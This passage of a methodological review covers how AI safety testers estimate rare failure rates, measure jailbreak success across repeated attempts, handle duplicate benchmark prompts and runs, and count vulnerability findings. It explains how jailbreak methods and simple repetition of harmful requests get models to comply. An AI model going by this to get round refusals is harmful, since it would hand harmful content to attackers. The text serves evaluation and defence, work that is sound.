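An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and an α of 0 gives the base model. Positive values move beyond the base model, further from the fine-tuned one. Suppose that at one step the base model picks an insecure token 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model picks it 0.1% of the time. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds of the insecure token by about ten, so the amplified model picks it 9% of the time at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

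ALE needs a value of α at which failures are common enough to measure but their rate has not started to level off. In the two-token example, the fine-tuned model's true failure rate is 0.1%. Extending the tangent to the logarithm of the failure rate at α = 1 back to the fine-tuned model gives an estimate of 0.14%. Extending the tangent at α = 2 gives 1.7%, or 17 times the true rate, because the curve has already flattened there.

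ALE chooses the α value at which to measure without labelling any outputs. It generates a small number of runs, usually 128, at each of a series of α values and calculates how far the amplified model has moved from the base model. The measure it uses, Kullback–Leibler divergence, requires only the token probabilities and tends to level off once nearly every output is a failure. ALE converts the divergence into a rough failure rate by treating outputs as if they differed only in whether they fail. It then finds the last stretch over which the logarithm of this rough rate rises in a nearly straight line, and measures at the upper end of that stretch, which is α = 4.5 in the password example. If no stretch is straight enough, ALE relaxes the criterion.

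ALE generates 1,024 fresh runs at the chosen point, α*, and labels them. In the example, 124 fail, or 12%. For each failure, the token probabilities show how quickly the chance of writing that exact text changes with α. Averaging these changes over all failures gives an estimate of s, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimated failure rate at any lower value α is then P* × e^(s(α−α*)), where P* is the failure rate at α*.

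One labelled batch therefore gives estimates for both the base and fine-tuned models. As a cross-check, ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same failures. It gives no extrapolated estimate if more than half of the runs fail, fewer than two fail, or the slope is not positive.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates of different versions of Qwen3-8B, 29 for short expressions and 12 for complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. They compared ALE's estimates with direct counts, the largest of which used about 200,000 runs. The tested rates were as low as a few in 100,000. The estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates in 37 of the 41 cases, and were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. The direct counts are also uncertain because some include as few as five failures, so the true rate could be a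 third as high or more than twice as high.

ALE saves mostly on labelling. For the short expressions, it needed about 14,300 labelled runs, compared with 56,100 for a version of importance sampling that uses a labelled pilot to choose where to sample. Including the unlabelled scan, ALE generated about 50,200 runs, so it saved little computing time over that version, which was also slightly more accurate on these tasks. The saving in labels matters most when people or expensive judge models supply them, but in these tests a parser or an automatic test did. ALE's advantage over direct counting is clearer. With about the same total number of runs, 1,024 for each of 49 short-expression rates, direct counting would show no failures for 30 of the rates.

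ALE made two large errors on complete functions. One estimate was about eight times too low and the other was five times too high. The 41 rates exclude another pair of models, for which ALE gave no estimate because 68% of the amplified runs failed, exceeding the limit of one half. Without that limit, the estimates for this pair would have been 11 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues added the limit after collecting the pair's direct counts. If the pair's two rates counted as misses, the result would be 37 out of 43.

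### The report of 30 times fewer runs

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri published *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* on the forum LessWrong. Like ALE, their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, blends two models' token probabilities and extends a line from where failures are common to where they are rare. They tested Qwen 3 4B together with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, on 200 harmful requests. They labelled runs at several points between the two models and fitted a line through the failure rates, whereas ALE gets its slope from a single point. The two methods are separate work by different authors, but the groups exchanged ideas. The post acknowledges discussions with Reichherzer, and the ALE paper cites the post as earlier work and acknowledges Pernice and Aranguri's contributions to ALE's early development.

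The figure of 30 comes from a test of how well the method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, then divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request with at least one compliance than to one with none. Their method matched direct sampling on this score with up to 30 times fewer runs. The score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The result supports using the method to decide which requests need more testing, but it doesn't show that a published rate would be accurate.

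Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two kinds of slope on 32 rates, using the same number of labels for each. A line through four points was typically off by a factor of 2.1, and ALE's single-point slope by a factor of 1.35. They used their own version of the four-point fit, at points chosen by ALE's scan, so the comparison doesn't test the forum method exactly as published.

### Finding, estimating and comparing

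A test designed to find one failure can use any prompt and alter the model in any way, because nobody needs to know how likely each attempt was. But as Yang and colleagues point out, an input that elicits a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A failure written by an amplified model shows even less about frequency, because language models give almost every text some probability. The text matters only if the original model has a realistic chance of writing something similar.

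An unsuccessful search is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model and failed against an acceptable one. Kaur illustrates this with campaigns in which an expert adapts each prompt to the previous reply. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the shift is only 1.5-fold. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Testers can measure the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but the rate against acceptable models is harder to establish.

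Estimating a rate requires a fixed judge and a stated population of prompts, as well as correct weights. The methods that alter a model's outputs estimate a rate for one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can change that rate greatly. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million replies. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 28%. An accurate rate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the product's overall failure rate. To estimate that, testers need rates for many prompts, averaged according to how often users send each kind.

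Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes the most data. About 300 prompts are usually enough to find a failure that occurs 1% of the time. But Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. Detecting a fall from 0.001% to 0.0005% would take about 3.7 million.

ALE can't replace this comparison. Its typical error, a factor of 1.4, is nearly as large as a twofold improvement. It also can't show that fine-tuning made a model less safe, because its estimates for the base and fine-tuned models always differ by a factor of e^s, and it gives no estimate unless s is positive. A developer who wants evidence that safety training worked needs direct counts, or an estimator that could also have shown that training made the model less safe. The importance-sampling cross-check could show either result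 if the amplified runs contain the important failures.

### Where extrapolation can fail

ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line below the point of measurement, where it has no labelled runs. A second kind of failure that fine-tuning didn't affect would break this assumption. Suppose failure A occurs in 10% of runs at α = 4 and becomes ten times rarer with each step down, while failure B occurs in 0.01% of runs at every level. At α = 4, nearly all failures are A, and the line predicts a rate of 0.0001% for the fine-tuned model. The true rate is about 0.01%, 100 times as high, and almost all of the failures are B.

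ALE's eightfold underestimate may have a similar cause. The direct count found eight failures in 100,000 runs of a task to read a file safely. In all eight, the model used the safe function but mishandled an error, so the code failed the security test but was not shown to be dangerous. Amplification had reproduced only one of the eight failing programs. Two importance-sampling estimates for the same model were also too low, by factors of 18 and 24, so different estimates can all miss the same failures.

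*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither the straight-line assumption nor the second model. It pauses the original model partway through its replies, groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to lead to a failure, and copies some of the likelier ones while dropping some of the others. Suppose two of 100 unfinished replies look likely to fail. The method could continue 50 copies in total of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.98/50. Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor, although a poor grouping makes it imprecise. The method helps little with failures that give no early sign.

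Nearly all these methods need token probabilities or internal activations, which outside testers of commercial models can rarely access. They are also largely untested on long tasks. The functions in the ALE tests were typically under 60 tokens long, while AISI's simulated attacks run for up to 200 turns. Importance weights become less stable as outputs get longer because they multiply small differences at every token.

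A direct count can check an extrapolated rate if testers fix the estimate first and then run the original model on the same prompt with the same judge. If the estimate is one in 100,000, then 300,000 runs should produce about three failures. Seven or more would be surprising, with a probability of about 3%. If the true rate were three times the estimate, the probability of seeing at least seven would be 79%, so the check would usually catch a dangerous underestimate that large. It would catch an overestimate less often. Only a count of zero would be surprisingly low, and if the true rate were a third of the estimate, the probability of that count would be only 37%.

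Running this check for every prompt would cancel the savings, but testers could do it for a random sample of prompts. They could also count failures at intermediate levels of amplification, where a few thousand runs may be enough. This would reveal a bend in the upper part of the line but could miss a failure like B, which becomes visible only near the original model. Either way, people should read the flagged outputs, because a judge's false alarms could easily outnumber failures this rare.

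## Jailbreak success rates when attempts are repeated

An attacker who asks several hundred times will probably see a failure that occurs in only 1% of attempts. This matters most for jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Researchers rank jailbreak methods, and the models they target, by attack success rate. Each harmful request is called a goal, and a method may get one attempt at each goal or hundreds.

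The jailbreak success rate depends on how testers combine repeated attempts. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that produce a harmful reply. Success within K attempts is the share of goals on which at least one of K attempts works. Success on every attempt is the share of goals on which all K work. A method with a 50% chance of success per attempt on a goal has a 97% chance of working at least once in five attempts and a 3% chance of working all five times.

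Success within K attempts is the right measure for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can recognise it. Success on every attempt matters to someone who needs the jailbreak to work reliably, for example to build an automated service on it.

### 392 attempts against one

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines a comparison between two jailbreak methods that had very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), succeeded on 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective.

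Generation Exploitation collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge model classified it as a success or failure. GCG took 500 steps to prepare its prompt for each goal but collected only one reply. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a success rate within 392 attempts, while GCG's 31% is a success rate per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. They suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using prompts from its 500 preparation steps.

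Many attempts can therefore make a very weak method look strong. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 98% of goals succeed within 392 attempts. But the result depends on how vulnerability varies between goals, as the table shows for three sets of goals with the same average vulnerability.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average per attempt | Within 392 attempts | On all 392 attempts |
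|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 98% | about 0% |
| 2% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 50% | about 0% |
| 100% for one goal in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A reader also can't calculate the average success rate per attempt from the success rate within many attempts alone. A rate of 50% within 392 attempts could come from goals that each succeed on 0.18% of attempts, or from a set in which half the goals always succeed and half never do. The average rate per attempt is 0.18% in the first case and 50% in the second. To calculate that average, a reader needs the number of successes for each goal, or at least a description of how those numbers vary.

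Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real data when they repeated Huang's experiment with 49 replies per goal under each setting and added higher temperatures, which make a model's word choices more random. For Llama 2 13B Chat, success per attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many goals but left fewer goals with almost no chance of success. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, success per attempt also rose more clearly with temperature.

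Unequal numbers of attempts can also make a jailbreak look more effective than sending the request unmodified. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per goal, but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, those single requests succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison scored 88%, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak helped. The results provide no evidence that the methods scoring below 60% work better than repeating the unmodified request 50 times.

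Jailbreak success rates with the same label may be calculated differently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of a method's prompts works. The GPTFuzzer jailbreak paper uses it for the success rate of the single prompt that works best across all goals. If a method has two prompts and each works on a different half of the goals, its Top-1 rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation.

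### Conditions for comparing two rates

Chouldechova et al. (2024) argued in an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper is less sweeping and gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

The first condition, called conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates estimate would be worth comparing even if testers had unlimited data. Testers should therefore define what counts as a harmful reply, which population of goals the rate describes, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed. The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG fails this condition.

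The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that the reported rates accurately measure those quantities. A rate can be invalid because of the prompts used. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which they said OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against the policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for only one. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

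The judge can also make a comparison invalid, even if it is equally accurate on both models. Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%, so the second model looks worse even though both give harmful replies equally often.

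Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a standard benchmark, with the same goals and judge for everyone, wouldn't solve these problems, because the same judge can make different errors on different models. *Fair ASR* (2026) adds that standard goals and judges do not equalise attack resources, since many evaluations let each method keep its original search settings. It instead gives all methods the same budget of calls to the target model.

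An identical procedure isn't always necessary either. To compare how often a product produces toxic speech in English and in French, testers need the same definition of toxic speech but different prompts. An identical procedure can also mislead. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's prompts, the new model's score no longer measures the same thing as the old model's, even though the test is the same.

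Testers often need detailed records of every attempt to correct a rate that fails either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues do not, however, object to attacking a model solely to find examples of harmful behaviour.

The authors describe comparable quantities as a necessary condition for comparing methods, which is slightly too strong. An unequal comparison can still show which method is stronger if the winner had fewer attempts and the judge was equally reliable for both. For example, if GCG had scored higher with one attempt than its rival did with 392, another 391 attempts could not have lowered GCG's rate.

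### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the number of attempts can affect success rates. They tested eight jailbreak methods on 50 requests from AdvBench against three small open models. They then varied the number of attempts for two of the methods, DeepInception and rewriting, against one of the models, Vicuna-7B. The same Qwen3 model, following written scoring instructions, judged the replies in both tests.

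| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget per goal | 1 reply | 5 searches, up to 25 replies |
| Original success rate | 32% | 64% |
| Revised budget per goal | 5 replies | 1 search, up to 5 replies |
| Revised success rate | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 percentage points in the original test and trailed by 50 in the revised one. Both gaps are more than three standard errors by the simple formula, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, because they ran each test only once and had not checked the judge against human labels.

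They also warn that the reversal doesn't show which attack is better, or that the number of replies alone caused it. Rewriting lost most of its replies, but also four of its five starting points, and within a search each revision builds on the one before. Equal numbers of replies also don't mean equal computation, because rewriting makes extra calls to revise its prompts and check for refusals. Testing five searches of one round each would keep the limit at five replies and help show how much the split between searches and rounds matters.

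DeepInception's results again suggest that some goals are more vulnerable than others. If all 50 goals had the same 32% chance of success per reply, about 85% should have succeeded within five replies, but only 66% did. With so few goals, this is weak evidence.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times without a jailbreak, using the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. No request succeeded on the first attempt. Within 100 attempts, the Qwen3 judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while one author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. A model can therefore refuse every request in a single-attempt test and still comply with many of them when users repeat them.

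The experiment also shows how repeated attempts magnify a judge's errors. A simpler judge, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 100%, but some of the replies it accepted were incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report success on about 40% of goals within 50 attempts, even if the model never failed. With 392 attempts, the figure would be 98%. Such errors may therefore have raised the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues found for unmodified requests, particularly because high temperatures produce more incoherent text.

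Testers need to check the judge's accuracy on the final result for each goal as well as on single replies. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend comparing an attack that gets five attempts with the unmodified request sent five times, and reporting success rates at several attempt budgets.

### Predicting success over more attempts

Directly measuring the success rate within 1,000 attempts takes many queries, most of them on the goals that take longest to jailbreak. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to predict this rate from about 100 attempts per goal. Their method, SABER, uses only the number of successes on each goal, whereas the extrapolations for rare failures need an altered model or token probabilities.

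Using each goal's observed success rate to calculate its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts tends to predict too little success. This method treats a goal with no successes so far as one that can never succeed. But a goal with a true success rate of 1 in 200 has a 61% chance of showing no success in the first 100 attempts, and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000.

SABER instead assumes that the chance of success per attempt, p, varies across goals according to a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes, depending on two numbers, α and β. Its average is α/(α+β). SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its p is low rather than zero.

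Averaging (1−p)^N, a goal's chance of surviving N independent attempts, over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that are still unbroken after N attempts. When N is large, that share is approximately

C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Success within N attempts is one minus this share. To avoid relying on the estimate of C, the main version of SABER starts from S, the observed success rate within n attempts:

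predicted success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

Suppose a method has succeeded on 80% of goals within 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the share of unbroken goals by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, from 20% to 8%. The predicted success rate is then 92%. If α is 0.16, the predicted rate is only 86%, because more of the remaining goals are nearly invulnerable. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that risk grows more slowly when α is small, although they write in one passage that it grows quickly.

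Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, using all 12 combinations of three jailbreak methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure the success rate within 1,000 attempts accurately. They then predicted these rates from a random sample of 100 of the attempts per request.

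SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper reports this as an 86.2% reduction in error. Its introduction gives an error of 1.25 points and a reduction of 89.6%, but the results for the 12 combinations support the 86.2%. The errors are for predictions averaged over five random draws, so a tester who makes one prediction should expect a somewhat larger error.

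The 86.2% measures SABER's advantage over a weak alternative, not over the earlier approach of fitting a line to the success rates at small numbers of attempts and extending it. Feng and colleagues treat that earlier approach as a variant of their own and find it less accurate than the main version.

In the same data, the ranking of two methods reverses as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own judge, the fitted distributions imply an average success rate per attempt of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for text augmentation. Text augmentation overtakes ADV-LLM at about 15 attempts, and within 1,000 attempts it succeeds on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM's successes are concentrated on requests where it nearly always works, so further attempts add less.

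SABER's accuracy depends on how well a Beta distribution describes the variation in vulnerability. Feng and colleagues tested the fit for all 12 combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. Predictions for the two that failed were within 2.3 points of the measured rates, while the marginal case had the largest error, 6 points. Two of the 12 predictions were too high and nine were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety estimate.

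The statistical model also assumes that attempts are independent and that each goal's chance of success stays the same, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal. The fitted numbers apply only to the goals, attack, target model and judge that produced them. Responses that the judge wrongly flags count as successes in the fit, and the prediction amplifies these errors. Feng and colleagues didn't test the strongest attacks or the most advanced models because of the cost.

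SABER can also overestimate success rates when some goals can never succeed, because a Beta distribution gives every goal some chance and the predicted rate therefore approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the earlier example, half the goals succeed 2% of the time and half never do, so the success rate is 43% within 100 attempts and can never exceed 50%. SABER, fitted to those 100 attempts, would predict well over 80% within 1,000. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a share of invulnerable goals to the model, but with few attempts these are hard to distinguish from goals that succeed very rarely.

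Testers can check for this by running the full 1,000 attempts on a random sample of the unbroken goals. In the example, SABER's prediction implies that about 15 of 20 such goals would be broken, but only two or three would be.

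## Duplicate prompts, duplicate runs and repeated findings

Many of AdvBench's 520 goals are close copies of one another, but jailbreak testers who report the share of goals on which an attack works usually treat each goal as a different request. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how many prompts are close copies in AdvBench and among HarmBench's 200 standard prompts.

Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the set reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99.

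More than 11% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.99, which only almost identical prompts reach. The share was more than 45% at 0.95 and about 89% at 0.85. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% at 0.85.

No threshold is generally accepted, so these percentages need a baseline. Golchin and Wetter applied the same measure to random samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They matched the samples to the safety sets in size, because a prompt in a larger set has more chances to resemble another. At a threshold of 0.85, about 6% of the problems were duplicates in the sample of 520, and 3.5% in the sample of 200. The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the difference between the safety sets and GSM8K, because AdvBench's prompts are short instructions that often open with the same words, while a mathematics problem is usually a story of several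 sentences. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should limit the effect of shared openings but may not remove it entirely.

For their own tests they set the threshold at 0.9 and kept one random prompt from each group of duplicates. This cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 and removed none of HarmBench's 200. Finding no failures on 207 independent prompts puts the failure rate below about 1.4%, compared with about 0.6% for 520.

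Different benchmarks can also share prompts. StrongREJECT, a newer set of 313 harmful prompts, includes 25 taken directly from AdvBench. A developer who reports good results on both sets is counting those 25 prompts twice.

Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication makes models look safer than they are, because copies of a request that a model handles well can dominate the set. That is plausible for models that refuse nearly everything, but Golchin and Wetter ran their ten models only on the deduplicated sets, so they have no direct evidence of it. Duplication can either raise or lower the rate of unsafe replies. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave unsafe replies to 21 of the 207 deduplicated AdvBench prompts, or 10%. If all copies of a prompt got the same result, its unsafe rate on the full 520 could range from 4%, if none of the 21 had copies, to 64%, if every discarded copy belonged to one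 of them.

### How merging can reverse a ranking

Merging duplicate prompts can change which of two models appears safer. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains 40 variants of a single request and 60 prompts that are all different. Model A fails on all 40 variants and 6 of the other prompts, while Model B handles the variants safely but fails on 12 of the others. Over all 100 prompts, A fails 46% of the time and B 12%. If the testers merge the 40 variants into one, A fails on 7 of 61 requests, or about 11%, and B on 12 of 61, or about 20%.

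Testers have three common ways to treat the variants.

| Treatment | Model A | Model B | Weight of the repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 prompts, with clustered errors | 46% | 12% | 40% |
| Keep one variant and remove the rest | 11% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Keep every variant but count each request once | 11% | 20% | 1.6% |

Clustering the standard errors widens the error bars without changing the rates. For model A, the standard error rises from 5.0 points to 21.9, which gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 89%. The 34-point gap between the models has a standard error of about 27. The wider errors show that the ranking is unreliable, but the method doesn't produce a better one. The method is also least reliable here, because a single group supplies 40% of the data.

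The simplest treatment is to remove all but one variant, which does no harm if the model treats the variants alike. Golchin and Wetter assume this when they write that one reply is enough to test a model on a given harmful intent. They didn't measure how often models answer near-duplicates differently, and Angell and colleagues' tests of reworded prompts show that wording can greatly affect the answer.

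When variants of a request get different results, averaging within each request uses all of them. For example, a test might have ten requests with ten variants each, and the model might fail on half the variants of every request. Averaging within each request and then across requests gives a failure rate of 50%. Keeping one random variant of each request also gives 50% on average, but with a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a single selection could easily give 30% or 70%. Testers gain nothing by discarding runs they have already made. Removing duplicates makes more sense before the test, when the saved runs can go to new requests.

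Merging corrected the misleading ranking in the example, but it didn't show that A is safer. After merging, A has 7 failures and B has 12. Two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven 13 to 36% of the time, depending on how many failures the two models share.

The reported rate could also change with the similarity threshold used to identify duplicates. In AdvBench, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 roughly doubles the share of prompts that count as duplicates. Testers also need a rule for chains, in which one prompt resembles a second and the second resembles a third, but the first and third have little in common. If testers choose the threshold and the chain rule after seeing the results, they can pick the combination that makes a model look best.

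### When repetition carries information

Merging the 40 variants also involves an assumption about how often users make each request, because it gives the repeated request the same weight as every other, 1 in 61. If users make that request far more often than the others, 1.6% is too low.

Let w be the request's share of the population that the rate should describe. Model A always fails on the request and fails on 10% of everything else, so its rate is w + 0.1(1−w). Model B's rate is 0.2(1−w). The rates are equal when w is 1/11, or about 9%. Model A is safer below that share, and model B is safer above it. The prompt set can't establish w, because its 40 variants of the request may only mean that its author found the request easy to rephrase.

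In a random sample of real use, such as the one in OpenAI's deployment simulation, each message appears about as often as it does in the product. Merging repeats would remove the frequency information that makes the forecast useful. These repeats also don't require clustered standard errors if the testers drew each message independently from a large pool, because a common request then has the same chance of appearing in every draw, whatever the earlier draws contained.

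Even in real traffic, whether to count duplicate messages separately depends on the unit being measured. If one automated account sends the same message 400 times, all 400 should count toward the failure rate per message, but the account should count only once toward the share of users who see a failure.

### Runs made twice by accident

Duplicate runs can arise unintentionally. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's yes-or-no judgements change after a conversation in which most answers were "yes" or most were "no". Each model judged 63 items under 13 conditions, one with no earlier conversation and twelve with earlier conversations of different kinds and lengths. The plan was to run each combination of item and condition ten times, for a total of 8,190 runs per model.

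For one of the twelve models, Qwen3 30B, the disk filled up after 2,360 runs and the program crashed. Temkit then accidentally launched two copies of the script meant to finish the job at the same time. Both copies read the same list of completed runs, so both started on the same 5,830 remaining runs. When they stopped, 2,186 of the planned runs had two results each and 272 had none.

The second result in each pair was a valid observation. The script derived its random seeds from internal Python values that change each time a program starts, so the two copies used different seeds, which also select the earlier turns of the conversation. The copies therefore produced independent samples of the same condition. If a log instead lists a single run twice, the second entry has the same seed and the same answer, so it adds no information and testers can delete it. Without a record of the seed or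 a run number, a repeated run and a duplicate log entry can look the same when the answer is only "yes" or "no".

The extra runs unbalanced the design because some conditions got more of them than others. In the worked design with 100 scenarios, five runs of each give an expected pooled rate of 6.8%. If a faulty restart repeated only the 50 runs of the ten pressure scenarios, about 25 of the new runs would fail, and the pooled rate would be 59/550, or 10.7%. All 550 runs would be valid, but each pressure scenario would count twice as much as each of the other 90 scenarios. Averaging within each scenario and then across scenarios would use every run and bring the expected rate back to 6.8%.

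Temkit instead kept the first result in each pair, which reduced the full dataset from 86,274 rows to 84,088, and also reported the results two other rules would have given for Qwen3 30B.

| Result kept from each pair | Average shift in the model's answers | Shift in standard deviations | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2 points | 0.10 | No |
| Random | 4.9 points | 0.17 | Yes |
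| Last | 5.8 points | 0.22 | Yes |

The three versions share 72% of their results. The other 28% determine whether Temkit can claim an effect for this model, and therefore whether the study found an effect in 10 or 11 of its 12 models. The rule hardly changes the other eleven models' results or the overall average.

Temkit calls the first-result rule conservative, which is fair in a study that claims to have discovered an effect, since this rule gave the smallest one. In a safety test that measures failure rates, choosing the rule that gives the smallest number would make the model look safer. Keeping the first result may also introduce bias, because when two copies of a script run at the same time, the first result may be the one that took less time to write, and quick replies may differ from slow ones. Averaging all the results within each condition would have avoided the choice, but Temkit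 doesn't report that average, and readers can't calculate it because the public dataset leaves out the removed rows.

Choosing which copy to keep after seeing the results can badly bias the reported rate. Suppose a model fails in 10% of runs and every run has an independent duplicate.

| What the testers keep | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| A random copy of each run | 10% |
| The safer copy of each run | 1% |
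| The worse copy of each run | 19% |
| Whichever full set of 100 runs has fewer failures | about 8.3% |

Choosing the safer copy of each run amounts to counting a failure only when both copies fail. Few testers would do this deliberately, but someone who sees two conflicting results and assumes the failure was a glitch is applying the same rule. Even if only 28% of the runs had duplicates, as with Qwen3 30B, keeping the safer copy of each would lower a 10% rate to about 7.5%. The bias in the last row is harder to notice because each full set is a valid random sample, and the bias comes only from choosing between them.

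Temkit's scripts now start only if the user has fixed the value used to generate the seeds. Two copies launched together would then use the same seeds, which makes their duplicates easier to recognise. They could still make the same runs, so testers also need a lock that prevents a second copy from writing to the same file.

### Counting distinct findings

Some tests produce a list of problems, and testers have to decide which entries describe the same problem. The security company Snyk studied this with AI agents that search code for vulnerabilities. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran three Claude models in five configurations on ten small JavaScript projects. Each configuration scanned each project five times with the same instructions, for 250 scans in all.

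They compared the results with a reference set of 44 vulnerabilities that Snyk's own scanner had found. The configurations produced 158 matches, counting a vulnerability once for each configuration that found it. Of these matches, 134 (85%) appeared in all five scans. The models also reported 161 findings outside the reference set, and only 22 of those (14%) appeared in all five.

| Number of scans that reported the finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
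|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra findings | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

In these counts, the total of distinct findings grows with the number of repeats, mostly through extra findings. The 161 extra findings appeared 355 times over five rounds, so a single round, in which every configuration scans every project once, produced an average of 71. The matched findings barely increase with more rounds, because one round already gives between 139 and 153 of the 158. Extra findings therefore make up about a third of the list after one round and half after five, although the models and the code are the same. Each round contributed an average of 16 extra findings that no other round had, so a sixth round would probably have added more.

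In a safety report, a count of distinct failures means little without the number of runs that produced it. A team that tests one model five times and another once will usually find more kinds of failure in the first, even if the two are identical. To compare them, the team should count distinct failures over the same number of runs for each model, for example by averaging the counts from random subsets of the larger test.

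The difference between 85% and 14% comes partly from the matching rules. Tal and colleagues treated two extra findings as the same only if they had the same vulnerability type, file and line number, but a finding needed only the same type to match the reference set. If a model reported the same flaw at line 40 in one scan and line 42 in the next, it would count as a repeated finding if it matched the reference set, but as two findings that each appeared once if it was extra. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions would change the percentages, but they don't report by how much.

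The configurations also differ widely, which the pooled figures do not show. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only five extra findings, all of which appeared in at least two scans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 62% appeared once. Three of the five configurations account for 150 of the 161 extra findings.

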